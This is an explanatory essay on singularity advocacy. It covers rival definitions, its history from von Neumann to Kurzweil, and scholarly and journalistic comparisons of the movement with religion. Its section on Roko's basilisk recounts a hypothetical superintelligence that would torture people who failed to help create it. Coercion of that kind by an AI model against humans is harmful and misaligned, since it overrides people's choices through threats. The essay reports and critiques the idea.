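# Singularity Advocacy: Religious Comparisons, Rhetoric and Standards of Evidence

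## What the singularity means and who argues for it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes so fast or so deep that present ways of life and forecasting no longer hold. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s, and for decades it was discussed mostly by novelists, futurists and a small circle of AI researchers. Now people who run AI companies say the singularity has begun. Mullick's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (2026) reports that Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made this announcement in July 2026 and that experts disagreed about whether he was right. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the same claim to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, in his lecture *In which I tell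 the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026).

Singularity advocacy is public argument that such a point is likely and near. Some advocates long for the event and others dread it, and they mean different things by "singularity".

### Three ideas under one name

AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided discussion of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he co-founded. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

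Members of the accelerating change school argue that technological advances lead to further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Some make the bolder claim that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and that they can therefore predict when future technologies will be invented.

The event horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole that no light can cross from the inside. Its proponents argue that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version of this view, nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as smart as it is.

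The third school expects an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers only half of another on average, the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to two improvements and the process dies out. If the average is above one, the series has no finite sum, and only physical limits stop the process.

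Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three together. Their core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past superhuman AI to 2099 is forecasting beyond a horizon that supposedly blocks all forecasts, and is also assuming that minds far faster than ours will improve chips at the old human pace.

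Even among the modest versions, one can be true while another is false. If human engineers with ever better tools kept speeding up technology for another century, but no machine ever outthought them, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion. If technology in general stagnated while one laboratory built a program that could improve itself, there would be an explosion with no acceleration leading up to it. Machines might also pass the best humans and then stall just above them because each further gain is so much harder than the last. That would not be an explosion, though it could still ruin our forecasts. An explosion also need not make everything unpredictable. A weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can foresee who will win. Critics who show that an exponential curve is bending and advocates who show that chips kept improving for fifty years are therefore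 both presenting evidence about acceleration, which neither refutes nor establishes the feedback loop.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded from years of work with philosophers and computer scientists that all careful accounts share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. On this view, Yudkowsky's rival schools look more like parts of a single hypothesis. That hypothesis is harder to satisfy because it requires all three parts, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as a serious critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He argues that smarter machines would be, on a cosmic scale, one more step in a long growth of complexity, no more important than earlier steps. Eden also found that some writers describe superintelligent machines, often as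 a mortal threat, while others describe people who merge with their technology and escape disease and ageing.

These distinctions apply to the announcements of 2026. Clark describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until humans find it hard to keep up, which is accelerating change with AI as the cause. He then quotes Vinge on progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence, which is a much larger claim. Clark's evidence includes AI's core insights into famous open problems in mathematics and a nearly tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. One can accept all of this as evidence of a faster pace and still doubt that a runaway has begun. Altman described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, and so dropped the discontinuity in Eden's definition.

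### From von Neumann to Yudkowsky

Acceleration is the oldest of these ideas. Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general law of accelerating progress on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and later extended the law to thought.

The word "singularity" came later, in Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann had that meaning in mind, and he does not mention thinking machines in the sentence.

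In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good saw both hope and danger in this, and thought that human survival depended on building one early. He did not show how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each round of design would take, and most later arguments about speed concern those two numbers.

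Vinge first used the term on a panel in 1982 and put it in print the next year in *Omni* magazine, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He thought the coming change would be as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As evidence, he said that novelists like him could now set a story in an intelligible world more than a century ahead only by putting a nuclear war in between.

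Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He suspected that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress.

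Vinge explained the jump in speed with an analogy. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection works, while humans run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials even faster would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals. He added that if the singularity can happen, it will, because a country that bans the research gives the economic and military advantage to others. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030. He also described what would happen if the prediction failed. If thinking machines were impossible, or if single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the singularity would never happen.

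The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned the focus to acceleration. His law of accelerating returns holds that progress in any single technology levels off, but a faster-improving technology then replaces it, so progress across the whole sequence is exponential. Fisher and Severini stress how widely he applies this law, from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life and brains, to a fusion of human and machine intelligence that spreads into the universe. Kurzweil expects people to keep up with the machines by merging with them, whereas in Good's version the machines leave people behind.

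In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky kept Good's loop but recast it as a problem about returns, asking how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Yudkowsky also changed the meaning of "singularitarian". Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, had coined the word in 1991 for a person who accepts the concept of the singularity. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Yudkowsky asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then redefined a singularitarian as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for the majority of humanity.

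Safety became part of this programme gradually. Yudkowsky was once sure that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical. In the 2001 revision, he said the matter was more complicated and acknowledged that such beings might have no reason to be fond of us and might break us up for spare atoms. By then he was turning from hastening the singularity to "Friendly AI", the problem of making sure that it went well for people.

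The term has since broadened. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry notes that Kurzweil applied it to his own vision of technology improving the world, and that others apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity. This matters for some of the criticism, because the zeal of an activist circle around 2000 is weak evidence about an economist who merely thinks a singularity is probable.

### The working vocabulary

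Many people who expect enormous change from AI now avoid the word "singularity" and talk about parts of the idea, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Fisher and Severini keep this definition deliberately loose, and no definition is accepted by everyone. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

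Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production. The software loop will probably close first, and it has the shortest delays because each cycle takes only as long as training a new model. Chip production comes last because it requires building factories. An intelligence explosion might need only the software loop, two of the loops, or all three.

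Rapid takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in months or a few years. It is distinct from recursive self-improvement, though people often treat the two as the same. Self-improvement could proceed slowly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has forecast a slow takeoff while also believing that an intelligence explosion is very likely. Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce a great leap before any self-improvement begins.

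### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, offer the most useful classification of the participants. Transformationalists hold that AI development could soon reach AGI and so change society. Skeptics doubt that AI can or will do so. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, which differ in how they handle the uncertainty of long-range prediction, not in how excited they are.

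Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. Fisher and Severini include Vinge, Kurzweil and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in this group, along with Altman, who has called the coming future "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists think the transformation is likely. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because his prediction depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and either condition could fail.

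Weak skeptics also model the long run but reach a different conclusion. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted many growth curves, argues that whatever grows under competition eventually flattens into an S-shape. His forecasts are open to the same kind of error as Kurzweil's. From early data, he expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Strong skeptics distrust long-run modeling itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden preferred short-range questions, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

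The strong skeptics are an awkward group, though, because Fisher and Severini also include the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a non-biological mind is impossible. Anyone who concludes from this that AGI will never come is making a very confident long-range forecast, not refusing to predict.

The scheme leaves open whether the transformation would be good or bad, so people who expect disaster are transformationalists too. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, is in the same camp as Altman and Yudkowsky, who is now one of the most pessimistic transformationalists. Clark is harder to place. He argues from this year's results rather than a law of history, which suggests the weak wing, but "The singularity is here" expresses little doubt.

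Fisher and Severini also argue that the camps disagree on three questions that science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether growth will speed up or flatten. But the third question is more open to evidence than they allow. Although nobody can take measurements from the year 2100, researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up its own development from one quarter to the next.

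### Three separate questions

In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan introduced an interview with Yudkowsky by comparing him to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan presented both as smart people who believe preposterous things. In 2007 Yudkowsky had already complained about people who dismiss the singularity as "geek religion" without understanding any of its three theses. Exchanges like this conflate three questions: whether the belief resembles a religion, whether its advocates argue for it well, and whether it is true.

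Whether singularity advocacy resembles religion, whether its arguments are sound, and whether its forecast is true are questions that call for different evidence. The first requires comparing texts, hopes and communities, the second checking premises and inferences, and the third examining machines, laboratories and economies. An answer to one may not settle the others. Fisher and Severini point out that in a 1983 magazine column, Vinge declared the singularity certain while calling the technical process behind it unpredictable and "not important". That argument is weak, but its weakness does not show that superhuman machines won't arrive. Good's argument is much tidier, but its conclusion could still be false if each new machine proves far harder to design than the one before.

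A rule in Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 separates motives from claims. He had no objection to singularitarians with religious motives, as long as their beliefs did not show in the engineering.

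## How belief in the singularity has been compared with religion

People usually compare the singularity with religion as a quip, but a few scholars have developed the comparison in detail. Some compare advocates' beliefs about what will happen, to whom, and why, while others compare conduct, such as worship, obedience and the shunning of outsiders. The two comparisons need separate evidence, because a person can hold an extraordinary belief about the future without joining or worshipping anything, and a group can behave like a sect over something mundane.

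### Geraci's scheme

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, gave the comparison of beliefs its standard form. Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that an apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text that recounts a divine revelation. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular science books about robots and AI, and called the modern version Apocalyptic AI. He later added a dualistic view of the world, which he listed first. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) also stressed a fifth element, that believers ancient and modern regard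 the outcome as certain.

His main modern texts are Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*, and *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University. Both men expect machines to overtake human intelligence soon, and expect people to keep up by "uploading", or copying their minds from their brains into computers.

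Dualism, the first of the five comparisons, is the loosest fit. In 4 Ezra, a Jewish apocalypse from the decades after Roman troops destroyed the Jerusalem temple in 70 CE, an angel tells Ezra that "the Most High has made not one world but two", the corrupt age in which Ezra lives and the age to come. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body and software from hardware, and they value the first of each pair far above the second. In an excerpt from his later book, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci notes that most apocalyptic believers objected to the bodies of sinful people, not to bodies as such. Their two worlds were good and evil. Moravec objects to the body because it thinks slowly and dies, which is closer to Plato's view than to Ezra's.

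The comparison works better for alienation. Ezra asks why God lets Babylon, a cover name for Rome, prosper while Israel suffers. The speakers in 1 Enoch, another Jewish apocalypse, complain that "we hoped to be the head and have become the tail". Moravec's complaint is about mortality. He calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death, and he and Kurzweil both lament how slowly we learn in the few decades we have. The mood is similar, but nobody has wronged Moravec's readers, and his future contains no judgment of the guilty. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, an earlier theological study of the same two writers and the physicist Frank Tipler, DeLashmutt (2006) observes that abolishing death would still not be the same as redemption.

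The obvious ancient text for Geraci's comparison of new worlds is the Book of Revelation, where John sees "a new heaven and a new earth" in which there is no more death. Kurzweil predicts that the "dumb" matter of the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Moravec describes robots spreading through space and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". His sequence of events also matches that of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces heaven and earth. Moravec expects a comfortable human idyll, supported by machines, before biological life gives way to digital life. Geraci and Robinson see obvious influence in this two-stage plan. The parallel is striking, though anyone who describes a large change as gradual will end up with stages.

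Religious texts and singularity advocates both also expect people to be transformed. In 4 Ezra, the faces of the righteous will shine like the sun, and the apostle Paul promises the dead a "spiritual body". Moravec and Kurzweil expect uploaded minds to live first in robots and later with no physical body of their own. In a virtual environment, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail, because they believe that a person is a pattern and that any exact copy of the pattern is the person.

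Lastly, both religious apocalypses and singularity advocates present the future they foresee as guaranteed. Ezra's angel says that God has "weighed the age in the balance" and measured out its times, and that nothing will hurry or delay the end. Kurzweil relies on the law of accelerating returns instead of God's timetable, and Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, suggests that the laws of physics themselves may lead to supremely intelligent machines. The guarantees are similar in tone but much less similar in substance, because a law of technological growth yields numbers that can turn out wrong. Geraci accepts this in a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, acknowledging that technological progress is quantifiable and that extrapolating from it is at least more promising than trusting a vision seen at night.

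Geraci does not claim that every writer on AI thinks this way. Besides the two main authors, he includes a handful of supporting ones, some of whom dissent. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to become cyborgs with computers added to their brains, so nobody has to leave the body behind. David Levy never makes clear whether people will upload themselves at all. For his book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life, but his scheme still comes from four bestsellers. The scheme is also partly circular. Geraci defines Apocalyptic AI as popular science that advocates immortality by uploading and the resurrection of the dead by simulation, so we should expect every example to have a heaven and new bodies in it. He found that the most widely read books on the future of AI around 2000 met this definition. A study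 of those books cannot show how many other people who expect a singularity would meet it.

Geraci wrote in 2010 that these promises matter because they shape public discussion of robotics, "whether or not they are plausible", so his analysis does not depend on the forecasts being false. He was worried about their influence. By then the ideas had reached *Rolling Stone*, professional engineering magazines and United States government reports, and he wanted readers and funders to see the theology in them and debate it openly. He also credited the forecasters with candour, since Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion. Geraci was less neutral in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he wrote that the resemblance to religion does "call into question" the arrival of transcendent machines. The next section examines whether it does.

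### Where the likeness comes from

Geraci argues that the resemblance arose because Western writers on AI grew up in cultures strongly influenced by Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto teaches that spiritual power, or *kami*, can dwell in rocks, rivers and things that people make. Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, wrote that robots have "the buddha-nature within them", though he has also denied that we can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rites for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of the emperor's accession, and some visitors prayed to it.

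The Japanese workers in these examples treated robots with far more ceremony than Kurzweil's readers do, yet they did not expect the world to end or people to escape their bodies. This supports Geraci's conclusion that Apocalyptic AI is only one of the stories a culture can tell about robots, but it cannot support his stronger claim that belief in transcendent machines and uploading is "the result of" Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Japan also differs from the United States in its labour relations, industrial history and much else, and a comparison with one country cannot separate the effect of religion from the effects of those other differences.

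Belief in the singularity has other possible sources. Late Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and Bentham treated progress as a law of nature, and many of their contemporaries thought it was speeding up. The hope of defeating death by technical means is older still. A Lawfare review of the science writer Adam Becker's work likens the dream of AGI to alchemy, whose practitioners sought wealth and eternal youth and persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to fund their research. The closest religious parallel to Kurzweil's cosmic history may be a modern one, from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He described an evolution from matter to life to mind, ending in the convergence of all life at an "Omega Point", and Kurzweil's epochs follow much the same order.

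Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, prefer to trace their ideas to secular sources. According to an essay posted by the Oxford Martin School, many of them say that they are continuing the work of the Enlightenment and that their philosophy rests on reason and empirical evidence. Most are atheists. But a secular origin is compatible with a religious one, since the Enlightenment's own faith in progress may owe something to Christian hopes for history. In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that both Western religious culture and universal human aspirations have shaped AI. If he is right, people anywhere might long to outlive their bodies, and the Bible would explain only the form that longing has taken in California.

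Syed Mustafa Ali raised a different objection in the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, arguing that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. On this view, the important thing about a story of salvation is who gets saved and at whose expense, which we cannot learn from a list of shared motifs.

### The rapture of the nerds

The earliest well-known version of the quip is in Ken MacLeod's science fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), which mocks the uploaders' great hope as "the Rapture for nerds". The more familiar wording, "the rapture of the nerds", became the title of a 2012 novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross. Both had already written stories in which uploading goes wrong. Geraci thinks such fiction helps spread the ideas it makes fun of by making them familiar.

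The Rapture is a specific doctrine of American evangelical Christianity. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Cole-Turner (2012) examined how well the joke fits by comparing Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) described the end of the world in detail. In Lindsey's account, Jesus first takes all true believers into the air, almost without warning, and gives them glorious new bodies. Seven years of tribulation follow, in which the Antichrist brings peace and then war. Christ then returns, reigns for a thousand years and puts down a last rebellion. Finally, he loosens the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth.

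Kurzweil's sequence also begins with events already under way, namely the acceleration of computing. It continues with uploading, the singularity, the saturation of nearby matter with intelligence and finally the awakening of the whole universe. He discusses a speculation called "transcension", in which a civilization that has filled its region of space makes a new universe and leaves this one. Cole-Turner found this idea oddly reminiscent of the Rapture.

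He wrote that the two men agree on three points: the changes will come within a generation, they will come in distinct stages, and we can know the stages in advance. Lindsey based his timing on a saying of Jesus about "this generation". He counted forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948 and suggested that everything could happen by about 1988.

Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about what causes the transformation. For Lindsey, technology only makes human wickedness more destructive, and people cannot change the outcome, only choose which side they are on. For Kurzweil, people build the technology that brings the transformation about. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference, because in Kurzweil's story too the human role shrinks once superhuman intelligence takes over. A more interesting difference is that Lindsey's God is there from the beginning and directs everything,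 while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence arrives at the end, as a product of the process. Cole-Turner calls Kurzweil's version a highly revised form of theism.

Cole-Turner also compared Kurzweil with two gentler evangelical authors, which weakens the rapture joke. Rick Warren thinks it futile to speculate about dates. Rob Bell describes people as God's partners in remaking this world and is very confident that love will win. Kurzweil is closer to these two than to Lindsey in trusting that the whole process is good. Cole-Turner suggests Vinge as the closer secular counterpart to Lindsey, since the coming superhuman power in Vinge's account may or may not be kind. Neither fully matches Lindsey, however, because Kurzweil gives dates without the terror, and Vinge's more frightening account has much less of a timetable. Both accounts also lack the defining feature of a rapture, in which the faithful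 are carried off and the rest are left behind.

### Immortality in software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot focused on the promise of eternal life. *Heavenly Computation* (Proudfoot, 2016), a review of Eric Steinhart's book *Digital Afterlives*, returns to an argument she first made in 2013 against Kurzweil and other "technological futurists". These writers promise resurrection and even immortality, which Kurzweil expects by 2045, and to keep that promise they need a theory of what makes an uploaded mind the same person as the one who died.

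Futurists usually rely on patternism, the theory that an upload is you if and only if it has the same pattern as your brain. Proudfoot shows that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose Ada dies and technicians make two uploads of her brain, B and C. Both have her pattern, so both are Ada. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other, so B and C are one person. But B may be cheerful while C is miserable, and one person cannot be both at once. Futurists can't simply forbid the second copy, because they recommend keeping backups in case of crashes.

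There are ways around this problem, but each has a drawback. Proudfoot herself has suggested that futurists might do better with fuzzy logic, in which identity can be a matter of degree. Steinhart drops the requirement of identity altogether. On his view, a person survives if a suitable future counterpart exists, even if that counterpart is not the same person. Proudfoot replies with an old objection from the philosopher Saul Kripke, asking why the good fortune of a different being should make it true that the original person will live again.

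Religious thinkers have faced this puzzle too. The philosopher John Hick proposed that God could resurrect the dead by creating an exact replica of each person in another world, and critics asked what would happen if God made two replicas of the same person. The two doctrines therefore share a logical problem as well as imagery.

Proudfoot also objects that futurists, like believers in a loving God, use human attitudes to guess the motives of superhuman beings very different from us, who might find those attitudes primitive. Futurists assume that future AIs will want to save everybody, out of curiosity about the past, gratitude to the people who made AI possible, or benevolence. Steinhart, for example, argues that building simulated worlds requires long-term stability, which requires social harmony, which requires virtuous individuals, and that virtuous individuals will build heavens. The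 same objection applies to Yudkowsky's early certainty that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, a view he later dropped.

She suspects that many futurists, like many religious believers, hold these doctrines to manage the fear of death. She exempts Steinhart, whose best universes also contain the most suffering. But Steinhart is unusual. He writes openly of gods, angels and a "Great Tree" of ever smarter divine computers, and he presents his view as a theology that materialists could accept. Few people who expect rapid progress in AI would say it describes their own beliefs.

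### What makes something a religion

A set of beliefs can resemble religious beliefs without being a religion. Scholars have never agreed on what makes something a religion, and their definitions fall into two types.

Substantive definitions identify religion by its content. The anthropologist E. B. Tylor defined it in 1871 as belief in spiritual beings. In 1966 Melford Spiro defined it more strictly as an institution of "culturally patterned interaction with culturally postulated superhuman beings". Because Spiro's definition requires interaction, someone who thinks that a superhuman being exists, or will exist, has a religion only if they belong to a group that prays to it, obeys it, makes offerings to it or deals with it in some other customary way.

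Functional definitions identify religion by what it does. In 1912, the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined it as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites people in one moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich focused on the individual's "ultimate concern", meaning whatever a person treats as mattering most. DeLashmutt applies Tillich's idea to Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler, and argues that technology has become an ultimate concern in their work.

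Both kinds of definition have a well-known weakness. Substantive definitions of religion have trouble with forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter. Functional definitions are too broad, since a political party or a football club can also give people rituals, loyalty and a purpose. A critic who calls singularity advocacy a religion in the functional sense may therefore be right but have said little about it, because the same would be true of many movements that nobody finds strange.

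Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI and religion, used the concept of implicit religion in a 2018 article on singularity thought experiments. The term refers to commitments that organize people's lives as religion does, although they do not call them religious. Geraci and Robinson report that, at the conference behind the 2019 symposium, she argued that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair in apocalyptic visions of AI. This would help to explain why enthusiasts and doomsayers so often come from the same circles, though it doesn't establish whether the anxiety is misplaced.

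### A church, a basilisk and a bundle

Way of the Future is the clearest case of an actual religion. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars, registered it as a church with the American tax authorities. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, quotes its stated purpose as the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski said in 2017 that this god would not cause hurricanes, but that he knew no other word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting it with "a couple thousand people".

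By Tylor's definition, this church is as close to religion as a belief in machines can get, and the worship its founder planned would also satisfy Spiro's. It has more trouble meeting Durkheim's test, which requires a moral community. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, draws on tax papers and interviews with the founder, and he describes no services, shared rites or members who helped one another. The founder could also close and reopen the church by announcement, which suggests it may not have been much of a moral community.

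Epstein considers Roko's basilisk a larger and more influential "belief community". It began as a post on the LessWrong forum by a user called Roko, who imagined a future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible. The sooner the superintelligence exists, the more good it can do, so it has a reason to push people in the past to hurry. It might therefore decide to torture, perhaps in simulation, everyone who knew that it could exist and failed to help build it. The threat can only influence people who have heard of it, so reading the post seems to put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned discussion of the subject, and Epstein quotes him as saying that the exchange had psychologically harmed some readers.

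Epstein calls this "AI hell", and the parallel with religion is good because both involve a powerful judge, eternal punishment, and a duty that begins when a person hears the message. But it is weak evidence about how people behaved. Epstein doesn't say how many people believed the argument or changed their lives because of it, and he concedes that many who imagine such things may not be entirely serious. Some readers lost sleep, and a moderator deleted posts. The subject became taboo, but no group of worshippers formed around it, and the leading figure tried to stop the idea from spreading, which would be unusual in a religion.

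Epstein's third example, Lincoln Cannon, is more straightforward because his religious belief is explicit. Cannon, a founder of Mormon transhumanism, believes in both God and the technology, and told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the coming singularity are "the same thing". When Epstein compared him with Kurzweil, Cannon replied that Kurzweil, unlike him, would say that God doesn't exist *yet*.

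The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to the movement for clearer thinking that grew up around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argued that these seven movements form one family, with overlapping members and common roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the family's vision of utopia drives the race to build AGI.

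James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already answered an early version of the thesis in 2023, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They objected that the label treats people with quite different politics as a single conspiracy. The objection has some merit. Yudkowsky appears in the history of at least three of the seven movements and now considers the race to superintelligence a catastrophe, while the heads of the companies in that race draw on some of the same ideas. Defenders of the thesis can fairly reply that a shared ancestry doesn't rule out such conflict, since Lutherans and Jesuits also came from one tradition and hated each other. But if hope and dread, and both building superintelligence and trying to ban it, all count as signs of the same faith, then knowing that someone belongs to the bundle tells us very little about what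 that person believes or will do.

Among the communities in the bundle, many rationalists and effective altruists share a vocabulary, a circle of friends and a sense of mission, and some give away a good part of their income, so they fit a functional definition of religion fairly well. They fit a substantive definition less well because, although many expect a superhuman being, hardly any propose to worship it, and the safety researchers among them are trying to keep it under control.

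### The charges of 2026

In 2026 the comparison moved from religious studies journals to the opinion pages, where it became an accusation. That August, Shullenberger (2026) wrote in the *Washington Post* piece *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* that the AI era often seems more occupied with theology than with technology. He likened Silicon Valley to a "burned-over district", a name for the part of New York State that had repeated religious revivals in the early nineteenth century. In his view, the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI share a "millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence", and their rivalry resembles the feuds of splinter sects.

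Shullenberger's explanation is that the industry used to supply means and now concerns itself with ultimate ends. His main evidence is an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager, which describes the pursuit of superintelligence as "the Interim Meaning of Life". That is ultimate concern in exactly Tillich's sense, and the essay is very strong evidence that singularitarianism around 2000 had a religious side. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because Yudkowsky has since turned against the project, as Shullenberger says, and the engineers who now build the models may never have read the essay.

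Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy scholar at Northeastern University, went further in September. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes a "cult of AI" whose members expect "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent" machines and plan to merge with them to form a new species. She thinks the cult's ultimate aim is to automate away human labour and autonomy and to replace democracy with rule by the very rich. Her main example is Elon Musk. His company SpaceX went public in June, partly on the promise of such machines, and he predicted in Davos that AI would be smarter than all of humanity within five years. Until 2025, Maréchal writes, she considered these ideas too outlandish to argue with, but she changed her mind because the believers had gained power.

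Much of this argument is about power and doesn't depend on the word "cult", which makes a further claim. Scholars who study such groups, most of whom now call them "new religious movements", look for features like a leader whom nobody may contradict, pressure to break with family and friends, and serious consequences for leaving. Some groups around AI seem to fit. In November *The New Yorker* profiled a Buddhist community in Vermont that wants to save the world from AI. According to the summary of that article in Creative Good's *The cult* (2026), the community's charismatic founder tells his followers to cut off all contact with the outside world. The AI industry looks rather different, since its staff move between rival companies and argue in public about whether their own products will kill everyone. Expecting omnipotent machines may be foolish, but that belief doesn't make someone a cult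 member, because cult membership depends on how people treat one another.

Maréchal's list of tenets also combines beliefs that people hold separately. AGI need not be conscious, let alone omnipotent, and someone can expect it by 2030 without wanting to be uploaded. But some people do talk about AI in religious terms. In the same New Yorker article, Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tests AI models, says that people around him talk unironically of building a "machine god".

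Critics with very different outlooks have compared the movement to a religion, and they can mean nearly opposite things by it. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, calls it "a new religion" and "an ape of Catholicism". Sammons can hardly object to religion itself, so his complaint must be that this one is false. Maréchal objects that the movement's followers believe things "divorced from empirical reality".

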